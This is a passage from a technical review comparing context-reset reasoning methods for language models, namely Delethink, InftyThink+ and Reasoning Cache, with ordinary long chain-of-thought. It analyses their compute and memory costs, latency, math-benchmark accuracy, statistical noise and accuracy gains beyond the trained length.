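The argument is plausible for this format. The markers around a summary are new entries in the model's vocabulary, added for the cold start, so a model that skipped that stage would be unlikely to generate them. It could still earn rewards by answering in a single chunk. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen single-chunk answers and have no summaries to improve.

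In the experiment they offer as support, Yan and colleagues compared training with and without a cold start (prior supervised training) in the ordinary LongCoT format, which has no summaries or resets. Without the cold start, the reward rose at first and then dropped sharply after the middle of training. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose sharply at the same time. A second run failed in the same way, while training with a cold start stayed stable. The result shows that the cold start stabilised LongCoT in their set-up, but the experiment did not test InftyThink+ without one.

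It also conflicts with the results of Aghajohari and colleagues, who started both their main Delethink run and their LongCoT baseline directly from R1-Distill 1.5B. Both runs lasted 1,000 steps with roughly flat entropy, so a cold start is not always necessary for chunked reasoning, or even for LongCoT with this model. The difference in sampling temperature may matter, since a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Aghajohari and colleagues used 0.6 in training, and Yan and colleagues used 1.0.

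Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Delethink needs no cold start. They list their own method's need for one as a limitation, because a new subject area may need new example data.

Prompting might be another way to get the first summaries. In the original paper, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill 1.5B only on ordinary long solutions. They then cut off its reasoning every 4,000 tokens and prompted it first to summarise, then to continue from the summary.

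| Method | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| LongCoT | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Chunks and summaries by prompting | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Chunks and summaries after InftyThink training | 29.4% | 35.5% |

Prompting alone did at least as well as LongCoT on AIME, though much worse on the science questions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could perhaps start from the prompted model, with no supervised examples of the format. Running InftyThink+ that way would test this. The case for a cold start is stronger for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no training after pretraining and probably needs examples of long reasoning in any format.

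### A written summary or a copied tail

The two groups criticise each other's designs. Aghajohari and colleagues object that InftyThink's constructed dataset locks the model into a single pattern, and Yan and colleagues object that Delethink's fixed boundaries ignore the natural structure of reasoning. Reinforcement learning partly addresses the first objection, since it lets InftyThink+ change what it writes in a summary and where it ends a chunk. But InftyThink+ still gets its starting habits, such as bulleted lists and segments of up to 6,000 tokens, from the constructed data.

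Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Delethink's copied tail has advantages besides being exact and saving tokens. The model can continue mid-thought, and the method needs no summariser, length checks or cold start. Their description of Delethink as more Markovian than InftyThink+ is harder to accept, because in both methods the next chunk depends only on the question and a bounded piece of text, and InftyThink+'s piece is smaller.

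InftyThink and InftyThink+ argue for summaries mainly because a summary can carry a result from the first chunk to the last. The model still has to copy that result into every new summary, and space is limited. After ten chunks of 6,000 tokens, a summary of about 1,000 tokens has to replace 60,000 tokens of reasoning.

Yan and colleagues also expect summaries to filter out false starts, which a tail would keep. This can fail, at least in a model trained only by imitation. In the coffee-shop problem, the summary included the faulty equation alongside the correct values. They also acknowledge that free text has no fixed way to mark which statements are established, which are guesses and which matter most, so the model has to work this out again in each chunk.

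The last advantage they claim is control. A summary is a separate, readable text, so a developer can limit its length, give it a fixed structure, check it with another program, or attach a reward to it. Delethink's tail has no comparable part to check, because the useful results are mixed with the rest of the reasoning.

Almost all of this is inferred from how the methods are designed. Yan and colleagues compare InftyThink+'s accuracy with Delethink's published results and call the comparison "apples-to-apples", but InftyThink+ had also received supervised training on a large set of worked solutions. Any difference in accuracy could come from that training as well as from the kind of carryover.

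## How much computation do context resets save?

Context resets sharply reduce attention computation on long traces. But attention is only part of a model's computation, and most traces in the published training runs were short. At those lengths, the measured gains came mainly from faster text generation rather than from less computation.

### How the cost grows with length

Suppose thinking for *n* tokens in one context takes *n*² units of attention work. In LongCoT, thinking *S* times as long takes *n*²*S*² units. Delethink keeps every context at *n* tokens. If half of each context after the first is carryover, each of those contexts adds *n*/2 new tokens, so thinking for *nS* tokens takes 2*S* − 1 contexts and about 2*n*²*S* units. Doubling the length of a long trace quadruples the attention work in LongCoT but only doubles it in Delethink.

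For a 96K budget and 8K contexts, *S* is 12 and Delethink needs 23 contexts. Counting tokens in thousands, the attention work is:

- LongCoT: 96² = 9,216
- Delethink: 23 × 8² = 1,472

Delethink needs about a sixth as much computation as reasoning without context resets. The gap is much smaller with the 24K budget of the main training run, where Delethink needs 320 units compared with 576 without resets.

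Peak memory is easier to estimate because each token takes a fixed amount of space in the KV cache. LongCoT's cache grows with the trace, while Delethink's never holds more than the question and one context. An 8K context needs a third of the cache of a 24K trace, which roughly matches the 70% smaller memory footprint that Aghajohari and colleagues report in their ICLR abstract. Compared with a 96K trace, it would need a twelfth of the cache.

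### Why short traces need slightly more arithmetic

Each token also passes through non-attention layers, whose computation per token doesn't depend on context length. Because the model processes its carryover again after each reset, Delethink runs most tokens through these layers twice, which nearly doubles their computation on long traces.

Aghajohari and colleagues calculated the total arithmetic for their 1.5-billion-parameter model with 8K contexts. Delethink needs slightly more arithmetic than LongCoT up to about 30,000 tokens (their main text puts the crossover at 32,000), but 17 times less at a million tokens.

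A simple model of computation connects these two results. Let *k* be the non-attention work per thousand tokens, in the same units as before. A LongCoT trace of *L* thousand tokens then takes *L*² + *kL* units, and each full Delethink context takes 8² + 8*k*. The two methods' totals are equal when *L* = 8 + *k*, so a crossover at 30 thousand tokens means *k* is about 22.

| Thinking tokens | LongCoT | Delethink | LongCoT ÷ Delethink |
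|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 608 | 720 | 0.84 |
| 24K | 1,104 | 1,200 | 0.92 |
| 96K | 11,328 | 5,520 | 2.1 |
| 1,000K | 1,022,000 | 59,760 | 17 |

The last row reproduces the published factor of 17. At 96K tokens, context resets cut attention computation by a factor of six, but total arithmetic by only about a factor of two.

### Why generation can still be faster

Memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits the speed of text generation. For every new token, the processor must read the cache of stored keys and values from memory. It handles many requests at once for efficiency, and their caches must all fit in memory together. Smaller caches take less time to read and leave room for more requests.

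Aghajohari and colleagues derive the effect from a model of a fully loaded processor. If each request has a prompt of *p* tokens and a response of *w* tokens, it is on average halfway through its response, so its cache holds *p* + *w*/2 tokens. When reading the caches takes up most of the time, the processor's output in tokens per second is proportional to

1 ÷ (*p* + *w*/2)

LongCoT therefore generates a response *S* times as long at 1/*S* of the speed, so generation takes *S*² times as long. Delethink's speed stays constant, so its generation time grows only by a factor of *S*.

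The LongCoT cache holds about 12K tokens on average over a full 24K trace. A later Delethink chunk starts with 4K copied tokens and adds 4K, so its cache averages 6K. The formula therefore implies that Delethink could generate text up to twice as fast.

### What the Delethink runs measured

The measured gain was smaller. These are the figures that Aghajohari and colleagues report for training with a 24K budget:

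| | LongCoT | Delethink |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per H100 | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Generating the traces | 170 s | 130 s |
| Backward pass (updating the model) | 70 s | 80 s |
| Whole training step | 248.5 s | 215 s |

Delethink generated about 40% more tokens per second, which is the "40% faster" in the ICLR abstract, but its training step was only 13% shorter. The backward pass took 14% longer, which fits the cost model's estimate of 9% to 18% more arithmetic for traces of 16K to 24K tokens.

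The traces were probably too short for a larger gain. With eight processors and 1,024 traces per step, the speeds and generation times in the table imply an average of 8,000 to 9,000 tokens per trace, so the average trace would barely have reached its first reset.

### The estimate for very long reasoning

The most striking figure for Delethink is an estimate. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that training the 1.5-billion-parameter model at an average length of about 94,000 tokens would take 27 H100-months with LongCoT and 7 with Delethink. (One H100-month is one processor running for a month. The abstract gives the average length as 96,000 tokens.)

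*The Markovian Thinker* estimates the cost of full LongCoT and Delethink training runs from the time taken by single training steps at an average length of 96K tokens. Neither full run took place, and according to the paper, LongCoT training with a 96K budget was beyond the researchers' computing resources. In a short Delethink run with a 96K budget, the model's traces averaged 36K tokens on AIME 2024 and 42K on AIME 2025, well below the 96K average used for the estimate.

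The estimated fourfold saving is still plausible, because it lies between the twofold saving in total arithmetic and the sixfold saving in attention, and context resets speed up generation more than the arithmetic suggests. In the ICLR version, Aghajohari and colleagues also plot generation speed at lengths from 16K to 96K tokens. LongCoT slows down steadily while Delethink's speed stays level, as the formula predicts. The main uncertainty is whether traces in a real training run would average that length and be equally long for both methods.

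### Latency with written summaries

InftyThink+ carries less text between chunks than Delethink, but the model has to write that text as well as read it. Yan and colleagues compare *n* chunks of *ℓ* reasoning tokens, with summaries of *m* tokens, to one context of *nℓ* tokens. In their proof, the ratio of attention costs is

(*ℓ* + 2*m*)² ÷ (*nℓ*²)

The 2*m* is there because a middle chunk reads one summary and writes another. The proposition has only one *m*, which understates the computation. Five chunks of 6K tokens with 1K summaries need about 36% of LongCoT's attention computation, compared with 20% if the summaries took no space.

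Yan and colleagues also measured latency, the time from a question to its final answer. The table shows averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Tokens per answer | Latency | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | LongCoT | 14,450 | 149 s | 10.3 |
| | InftyThink+ | 20,020 | 100 s | 5.0 |
| | InftyThink+ with efficiency reward | 10,660 | 48 s | 4.5 |
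| Qwen3-4B-Base | LongCoT | 13,630 | 535 s | 39.2 |
| | InftyThink+ | 15,690 | 265 s | 16.9 |
| | InftyThink+ with efficiency reward | 10,320 | 155 s | 15.0 |

On the smaller model, resets roughly halved the time per token, but the model wrote 39% more tokens, so latency fell by a third. The efficiency reward, which favours correct answers in fewer chunks, cut latency by another half. Almost all of that second cut came from writing fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by a few points.

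On the November 2025 HMMT problems, InftyThink+ answered faster than LongCoT without using fewer tokens. LongCoT used 21,480 tokens and took 240 seconds per answer. InftyThink+ used 43,000 tokens and took 196 seconds. With the efficiency reward, it used 21,890 tokens and took 97 seconds.

Resets also reduced the number of extremely slow answers. But these measurements come from a system under heavy load, with up to 1,024 requests at once on eight processors. Resets would probably save less time on a single request, because it wouldn't have to share memory with other requests' caches.

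### Training time for InftyThink+

Yan and colleagues report that a training step took about 300 seconds with LongCoT and 225 with InftyThink+, a 25% reduction even though InftyThink+ had a larger thinking budget. With the efficiency reward, InftyThink+'s step time fell gradually during training to about 175 seconds, roughly 40% below LongCoT's.

The saving is less certain than these figures suggest. The paper's introduction reports an 18.2% training speedup, which would correspond to a LongCoT step of 275 seconds, but an appendix puts that step at around 325 seconds. Yan and colleagues don't explain the differences. InftyThink+ without the efficiency reward saved between 18% and 31% of the time per step, depending on which LongCoT time is used as the baseline.

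### Chunk size, carryover size and extra tokens

Each Delethink context after the first adds *C* − *m* new tokens, so the attention work per new token is about

*C*² ÷ (*C* − *m*)

A large carryover can cancel the saving. To compare carryover sizes, Aghajohari and colleagues held *C* at 8K and adjusted the iteration cap to keep the budget at about 44K tokens. One LongCoT context of that length takes 44² = 1,936 units of attention work.

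| Carryover | Contexts | Attention work |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 6 | 384 |
| 2K | 7 | 448 |
| 4K | 10 | 640 |
| 6K | 19 | 1,216 |
| 7K | 37 | 2,368 |

With a 7K carryover, Delethink uses more attention computation than LongCoT and processes 296K tokens to produce 44K. Cutting the carryover from 4K to 1K reduces attention computation by 40%, which is worthwhile only if the model can continue its reasoning from 1K tokens.

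With the carryover at half the context, shrinking the whole context from 8K to 2K tokens cuts attention work per new token by three quarters. But by the compute estimate above, total arithmetic falls by only about 20%, because the other layers do the same work as before. Very short contexts can also lengthen the reasoning. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran R1-Distill models in 2K contexts without further training, the models almost never finished within the budget.

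Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in InftyThink+ when they compared segment sizes of 4K, 6K and 8K tokens. Larger segments led to fewer chunks but higher latency, and 6K often gave accuracy close to that of 8K in much less time.

A model may also use more chunks simply because the cap is higher. When Yan and colleagues trained with caps of 3, 5 and 10 iterations and no efficiency reward, the average number of chunks settled at about 2, about 3, and between 5 and 6, respectively.

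Reasoning Cache is the most extreme example, because it runs for a chosen number of rounds and takes its answer from the last one. Wu and colleagues trained with a 16K-token budget, which kept training responses short, and then tested with budgets of up to 512K. Token use rose in proportion to the budget. Compared with stopping at 16K, running to 512K would take about 1,000 times as much attention computation in a single context, but only about 32 times as much with resets.

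## How accurate are the trained models on math benchmarks?

With the same thinking budget, Delethink scores about the same as LongCoT training or slightly better. InftyThink+ beats its LongCoT baseline clearly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and narrowly on a 4-billion-parameter one, but it has a larger budget than the baseline. All of these scores come from the teams that developed the methods.

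The trained models' scores are low by current standards. The best model trained by reinforcement learning with context resets gets 52% on AIME 2024. Aghajohari and colleagues measured 54.4% for R1-Distill 7B, a larger model from the same family as the one they trained, using ordinary long chain-of-thought reasoning (LongCoT) and no further training. The leading models of late 2026 solve nearly every problem on contests like AIME and HMMT.

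### How large a difference matters?

The variance formula for avg@*k* scores, *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Qk*), gives a rough idea of how far apart two scores can be by chance. Suppose a model solves AIME's 30 problems 40% of the time, and the evaluator samples 16 answers to each. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (30 × 16) = 0.0005, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large. A common rule of thumb is to ignore differences smaller than twice their standard error.

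| Answers per problem | Used for | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Twice that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | InftyThink | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 32 | InftyThink+ | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 128 | Delethink | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard. A problem that the model always or never solves adds no sampling noise. When Aghajohari and colleagues estimated the noise directly by resampling from 256 answers per problem, the standard error at *k* = 128 was below 0.4 points, about half what the formula gives.

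Sampling more answers doesn't reduce the other sources of error, such as the choice of problems. If a model's success rates on individual problems have a standard deviation of 35 points, its average over 30 problems has a standard error of 35 ÷ √30, or 6.4 points, as an estimate of its ability on similar problems. Testing two models on the same problems cancels part of this error, but a few problems may still happen to suit one method.

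Accuracy also varies between training runs, since two runs with identical settings produce different models. Yan and colleagues ran InftyThink+ training three times and got similar accuracy curves, but they did not repeat the LongCoT run they compare it with. Aghajohari and colleagues report no repeat runs.

### Delethink at the same budget as LongCoT

The main comparison is between two models with a 24K thinking budget, one trained with Delethink and the other with LongCoT. Both start at the same accuracy. After training, the Delethink model scores higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. It matches or slightly beats the LongCoT model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Neither model was trained on science or programming, and both improved only modestly on those two tests.

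Aghajohari and colleagues plot these scores without printing the numbers, but another of their results allows a rough estimate for the LongCoT model. Running that model in chunks with a larger budget raised its AIME 2025 score by nearly 4 points, almost as much as reinforcement learning had. The model scored 23.6% before reinforcement learning, so training probably brought it to about 28%.

A second baseline, LongCoT with a budget of 8K tokens, scores 5.5 points below Delethink. Both models reason in contexts of at most 8K tokens, so the difference comes from Delethink's extra chunks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model writes about 17,000 tokens on a typical AIME 2024 problem, which would take it into a fourth Delethink chunk.

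The AIME 2024 result is the least reliable of the five because Aghajohari and colleagues also used that contest to choose the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run. A checkpoint chosen this way tends to do better on those 30 problems than on new ones. They chose the LongCoT checkpoint the same way, so the selection inflates both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 don't have this problem.

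Each method was trained only once, so a small lead could come from the training run rather than the method. In the ICLR abstract, Aghajohari and colleagues claim only equal performance, which is therefore the safer conclusion. In the preprint, they speculate that Delethink may do better because models see mostly short texts in pretraining and may reason better in short contexts, but they did not test this.

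Smaller contexts lowered accuracy. With 4K contexts and the same 24K budget, the trained model scored slightly below the 8K version on AIME 2024. With 2K contexts, it started much lower and stayed below both throughout training, but ended above the untrained model's score.

### Delethink with a 96K budget

After its 150 extra training steps, the long-budget model scored 49% on AIME 2024. Its traces there averaged 36,000 tokens, or about eight chunks.

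The new model did at least as well as the 24K model, even when Aghajohari and colleagues gave the 24K model a 128K budget at test time. A larger test-time budget therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, and the additional training must have helped, whether through its larger budget or its harder problems. The 49% score shows that Delethink training can continue to long traces, but without a LongCoT run for comparison, it doesn't show that Delethink works better than LongCoT at that length.

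### InftyThink with supervised training only

Yan and colleagues compared the original InftyThink with LongCoT models fine-tuned on the same solutions. Each cell in the table lists the LongCoT score, then the InftyThink score.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.2% / 79.6% | 16.0% / 26.0% | 26.5% / 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% / 91.3% | 32.9% / 44.0% | 43.9% / 53.0% |
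| R1-Distill 1.5B | 85.5% / 88.1% | 24.8% / 29.4% | 34.7% / 35.5% |

The gains on the two Qwen2.5-Math models are too large to be noise. In each of three further pairs of training runs on the 1.5B model, InftyThink led by 12 to 15 points on AIME 2024. The larger Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse on MATH500 with InftyThink than with LongCoT, but both improved by 2 to 5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Results on AIME 2025 were mixed, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from 37.3% to 44.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B slipping from 36.9% to 36.3%.

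Some of InftyThink's advantage over LongCoT comes from a difference in length limits. Yan and colleagues give the limit for the main experiments as about 32,000 tokens, but the LongCoT scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are identical to those they report elsewhere in the paper for a limit of 16,000. With 32,000 tokens, the same model scores 77.8% on MATH500, 18.8% on AIME 2024 and 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond. This reduces InftyThink's lead from 10.0 points to 7.3 on AIME 2024 and from 4.3 to 1.8 on MATH500. InftyThink could still use more tokens, with ten chunks of up to 8,192 each, or about 80,000 in total.

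The Qwen2.5-Math models have a native context window of only 4,000 tokens, so LongCoT takes them well beyond the lengths they saw in pretraining. To correct for this, Yan and colleagues rescaled the 7B model's position encoding, which tells it where each token is, to cover 32,000 tokens before LongCoT training. Accuracy on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond rose from 43.9% to 48.3%, closing about half the gap to InftyThink, so the short window explains some of InftyThink's advantage there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell slightly to 30.6%, so the correction didn't reduce InftyThink's advantage on that benchmark.

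### InftyThink+ on the 1.5-billion-parameter model

Yan and colleagues gave the LongCoT baseline a cold start on the same collection of solutions as InftyThink+, but without summaries. They then trained both models with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The "before" scores in the table were measured after the cold start and before reinforcement learning. The InftyThink+ scores are for the version trained without the efficiency reward.

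| Test | LongCoT before | LongCoT after | InftyThink+ before | InftyThink+ after | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.20% | 89.63% | 86.54% | 91.56% | 1.9 points |
| AIME 2024 | 26.67% | 38.75% | 29.48% | 50.94% | 12.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | 24.48% | 31.04% | 27.92% | 35.83% | 4.8 points |
| HMMT February 2025 | 14.48% | 16.67% | 14.17% | 18.75% | 2.1 points |
| HMMT November 2025 | 11.87% | 16.35% | 12.19% | 21.67% | 5.3 points |
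| GPQA-Diamond | 29.40% | 29.81% | 32.31% | 37.50% | 7.7 points |

InftyThink+ scores higher than LongCoT on every test, and it gains most of its lead during reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, training adds 21.5 points to InftyThink+ and 12.1 to LongCoT. InftyThink+ also leads after training on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where it scores 67.7% and LongCoT scores 60.4%.

InftyThink+'s 12-point lead on AIME 2024 is unusually large. Its lead averages about 4 points on the three contests from 2025, which is probably a better estimate of what the method adds. The 2025 contests took place after DeepSeek released R1-Distill in January 2025, whereas the 2024 problems were already public and the model may have seen them in training. Such exposure wouldn't obviously favour InftyThink+, though, because both methods start from the same model.

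InftyThink+ compares less favourably with the LongCoT model in the training logs than on the benchmarks. The LongCoT model's average reward on the training problems rose from 0.55 to 0.62, and InftyThink+'s from 0.37 to 0.53. Yan and colleagues emphasise the faster growth, but InftyThink+ still finished lower. This may be because the logged average counts chunks instead of attempts, which would give long failures extra weight. Yan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy with the benchmark scores.

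### Does InftyThink+ win because it thinks for longer?

The trained InftyThink+ model writes longer answers than its baseline, LongCoT, averaging 23,400 tokens on AIME 2024 compared with 18,300. In tests, Yan and colleagues stopped LongCoT at about 32,000 tokens but let InftyThink+ use ten chunks of up to 8,000 tokens each, or 80,000 in total. InftyThink+ averaged 43,000 tokens on the November HMMT problems, which is more than LongCoT was allowed. Training allowed only five chunks, so some of these answers exceeded the training limit.

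The version trained with the efficiency reward allows a fairer comparison with LongCoT, because it uses fewer tokens on most tests and about the same number on the November HMMT. The table gives accuracy after training, with average tokens per answer in brackets.

| Test | LongCoT | InftyThink+ | InftyThink+ with efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.6% (5.9K) | 91.6% (6.1K) | 90.0% (3.4K) |
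| AIME 2024 | 38.8% (18.3K) | 50.9% (23.4K) | 44.0% (13.1K) |
| AIME 2025 | 31.0% (18.1K) | 35.8% (26.3K) | 32.9% (17.5K) |
| HMMT February 2025 | 16.7% (20.8K) | 18.8% (31.8K) | 17.1% (18.2K) |
| HMMT November 2025 | 16.4% (21.5K) | 21.7% (43.0K) | 18.4% (21.9K) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.8% (15.5K) | 37.5% (24.3K) | 35.5% (8.7K) |

(Yan and colleagues print 7.45K tokens for the efficiency version on AIME 2025, which must be a misprint for 17.45K. They give the change from 19.18K as −1.73K and the average over four tests as 10.66K, and both figures require 17.45K.)

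The efficiency version still beats LongCoT on all six tests, so extra tokens can't fully explain the improvement. But its lead on AIME 2024 is 5.2 points instead of 12.2, and its leads on the three 2025 contests are between 0.4 and 2.1 points, each small enough to be noise. On this model, InftyThink+ probably improves accuracy modestly through the format itself and more by reasoning for longer with a reasonable amount of compute.

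### Smaller gains on Qwen3-4B-Base

After their cold starts, the two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base were almost level, with average scores of 53.8% for LongCoT and 53.7% for InftyThink+. These are the scores after reinforcement learning:

| Test | LongCoT | InftyThink+ | InftyThink+ with efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.3% | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.3% | 39.5% | 36.8% |
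| GPQA-Diamond | 47.0% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| Average | 57.1% | 58.7% | 56.7% |

InftyThink+ leads by 1.2 to 2.0 points on each of the four tests. Both AIME leads are well within the noise for 32 answers per problem, although the consistent lead across all four tests is some evidence of a real difference. With the efficiency reward, InftyThink+ falls slightly behind LongCoT on three of the four tests but uses about a quarter fewer tokens on average. The main benefit of resets on this model is therefore speed.

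The 4B model's smaller gain fits the original InftyThink results, where larger models also gained less. Yan and colleagues suggest that summaries partly make up for a small model's limited capacity. But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the 4B model was trained for only half as many steps. If the gain shrinks as models get larger, the 1.5B results overstate how much the method would help larger models.

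### Is InftyThink+ more accurate than Delethink?

Yan and colleagues plot InftyThink+ above Delethink throughout training on both years of AIME. The two methods do share a base model, a set of training problems, a batch size and a learning rate. But the comparison uses Delethink's published curve, which for AIME 2024 stops at 700 steps. Several other conditions also differ:

| | Delethink | InftyThink+ |
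|---|---|---|
| Supervised training first | None | Cold start on long solutions with summaries |
| Training budget | 24K tokens | About 50K tokens |
| Temperature in training | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Temperature in tests | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Grading of test answers | A rule-based program | A 7-billion-parameter language model |

Test conditions alone can change a score by several points. Before any further training, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 22.5% on AIME 2024 in the original InftyThink paper by Yan and colleagues, but 29.3% when Aghajohari and colleagues tested it. Sampling noise would not normally produce a gap of almost 7 points, so scores from separate papers are hard to compare unless they are far apart.

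The cold start may not be the most important difference, though it is the most obvious. The baseline scored 26.67% on AIME 2024 after a cold start on the same solutions in LongCoT format, no higher than Aghajohari and colleagues measured for the released model. The extra data alone evidently didn't make the model much better at mathematics. It could still have helped during reinforcement learning, since Yan and colleagues found that LongCoT training in their set-up became unstable without it.

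Another possible explanation for any advantage over Delethink is that InftyThink+ chooses where each chunk ends. Yan and colleagues tested this by interrupting the trained model after every 5,000 tokens and making it summarise. Its score fell by 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and 2.8 on AIME 2025. The model might have done better with fixed stopping points if it had trained with them, so the freedom to choose explains at most a few points of any advantage.

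The larger budget may matter more. Delethink's 96K model scored 49% on AIME 2024, 2 points below InftyThink+, a difference that could easily be noise. It used 36,000 tokens per answer, compared with 23,400 for InftyThink+, so summaries may allow a model to reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens. Testing that would require training with both methods from the same starting checkpoint with equal budgets, and grading the answers with the same program.

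## Why does accuracy keep rising past the trained length?

A developer can give a trained Delethink or InftyThink+ model more reasoning than it had in training by raising the iteration cap. Researchers call any resulting rise in accuracy test-time scaling. Models that reason with context resets often show it well past their trained length, while LongCoT models rarely do. There are three possible explanations: resets may keep a model from stopping too early, they may give it more attempts at the problem, or the model may build on the results in its carryover. Only the last requires the carryover to contain useful work.

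### Delethink beyond 24,000 tokens

Aghajohari and colleagues let the Delethink model from their main run, trained with a 24K budget, reason for up to 128K tokens, which takes 31 chunks instead of 5. Its accuracy kept rising on every benchmark, whereas the LongCoT models trained with budgets of 8K and 24K levelled off at about their trained lengths.

Two things can make a LongCoT model's accuracy level off past the trained length. In training, an answer that comes after the limit gets no reward, so the model learns to finish before the limit. If the model continues past it, its context becomes longer than any it trained on, and Wu and colleagues point out that such reasoning is often repetitive and verbose. Delethink avoids the second problem by keeping each context within 8K tokens.

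The shape of the curve also depends on how the researchers measured it. They generated long traces and cut each one off at the budget they were testing. A trace that has already ended keeps its answer at every larger budget, and one that has not ended usually counts as wrong. Accuracy is therefore very unlikely to fall as the budget grows, though it can level off.

Accuracy can also rise when no chunk builds on earlier work. Suppose that after 24K tokens, 30% of traces are right, 20% are wrong and 50% are unfinished. If each further chunk ends 2% of the unfinished traces with a right answer and 2% with a wrong one, accuracy reaches 46% at 128K tokens.

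Aghajohari and colleagues also write that the trained model solves some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140K tokens. They cite a plot for R1-Distill 1.5B before any Delethink training, with a limit of 128K tokens. In that plot, the model solves three of the thirty problems much more often when it reasons for longer in chunks. This supports the general point about long traces, but not the 140K figure or the claim about the trained model.

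### Untrained models improve too

Running a model in Delethink's format, called Delethink tracing, raises accuracy on AIME even without training. The table compares it with LongCoT for three R1-Distill models.

| Model | AIME 2024, LongCoT | AIME 2024, Delethink tracing | AIME 2025, LongCoT | AIME 2025, Delethink tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3% | 37.2% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 54.4% | 64.1% | 40.5% | 47.1% |
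| 14B | 68.9% | 71.8% | 52.8% | 52.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the differences were between −0.5 and +1.9 points.

LongCoT and Delethink probably had different token budgets. LongCoT had 32K tokens, but Aghajohari and colleagues don't give Delethink's budget. They describe the budgets as equal in the text, but write in the caption that each method used its "native scaling protocol". Elsewhere in the paper, Delethink tracing with 8K contexts roughly matches LongCoT at ordinary lengths and scores higher on AIME only with a larger budget, so the higher scores most likely come from longer traces.

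A larger budget for LongCoT would not close the gap, because its accuracy on AIME stops rising at about 32K tokens. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning in chunks lets the models keep improving with more tokens after LongCoT has stopped, but not that it is better with the same number of tokens.

These results show that Delethink training can explain only part of the test-time scaling. Without any reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model reached 29.5% on AIME 2025 when reasoning in chunks, slightly above the rough estimate of 28% for the same model after LongCoT training. Training improves the model's reasoning, but the model could already continue past its usual length before training.

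### Does a short context hide how much of the budget is gone?

The LongCoT-trained 24K model had never trained with resets, but it gained nearly 4 points on AIME 2025 when Aghajohari and colleagues ran it in 8K contexts with a larger budget.

The paper suggests that the short context creates an "infinite budget illusion". The LongCoT model learned to finish before token 24,576. After a reset, the software restarts the token numbering, so a model that has written 60,000 tokens still has at most 8,000 in its context. It never reaches the positions where it learned to finish, and it keeps reasoning as if most of its budget remained.

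The researchers also did a second run with 16K contexts, but they describe the result inconsistently. In the text, they write that the effect vanishes at 16K. In the plot's caption, they write that accuracy keeps rising at both sizes and that 8K gives the larger gain. Either result fits the hypothesis, since a 16K context brings the model closer to its trained limit. But either would also fit if the model reasons better in short contexts. Comparing how often the model ends its response at each context size would help to separate the two explanations.

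Results from the untrained 1.5B model give some further support. With 4K contexts, its accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget and overtook that of the 8K version on both years of AIME and on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suspect that the model ends its response less often because it never sees a long context. With 2K contexts this effect goes too far, and the models almost never finish. The advantage of 4K contexts was smaller in the 7B and 14B models.

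### Telling a finished model to wait

If early stopping were the whole problem, any method that prevents it should help. Budget forcing is the simplest one. When the model ends its reasoning, the software replaces the ending with the word "Wait" and lets the model continue with all the earlier reasoning still in context.

Aghajohari and colleagues tried this on the R1-Distill models with a budget of 32K tokens and up to 20 forced continuations. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary LongCoT in nine of twelve comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on the 14B model. As the number of continuations increased, the 1.5B model's average output length on AIME 2024 rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while its accuracy fell steadily.

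In one example, the model found the correct answer, 113, to a geometry problem in 9,287 tokens. It reached 113 again after each of the first two forced continuations. After the third, it reconsidered steps it had already settled, ran into a contradiction and answered 15.

Budget forcing did help a different model on math. When Wu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general instruction-following model that also reasons well, its score rose from 46.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2025 and from 39.8% to 46.7% on the November 2025 HMMT, but fell from 23.3% to 20.1% on science questions. After the first few continuations, the model rarely changed its answer and often repeated itself. R1-Distill models may have had less to gain because they already check their work at length.

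Budget forcing is not a clean control for Delethink, though, because it reopens attempts the model has finished, including correct ones, while Delethink only extends unfinished attempts. Budget forcing's failures show that extra tokens can do harm, but they don't show that the carryover makes Delethink's extra tokens useful.

### How Reasoning Cache works

Reasoning Cache also makes a model continue after it has answered, but it replaces the old reasoning with a summary first. Wu and colleagues run it in rounds:

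1. The model reads the question and the latest summary, if there is one, and reasons for up to 16K tokens. It normally ends with an answer.
2. Under a second instruction, the model reads this reasoning and the previous summary, and writes an updated summary of up to 2,048 tokens.
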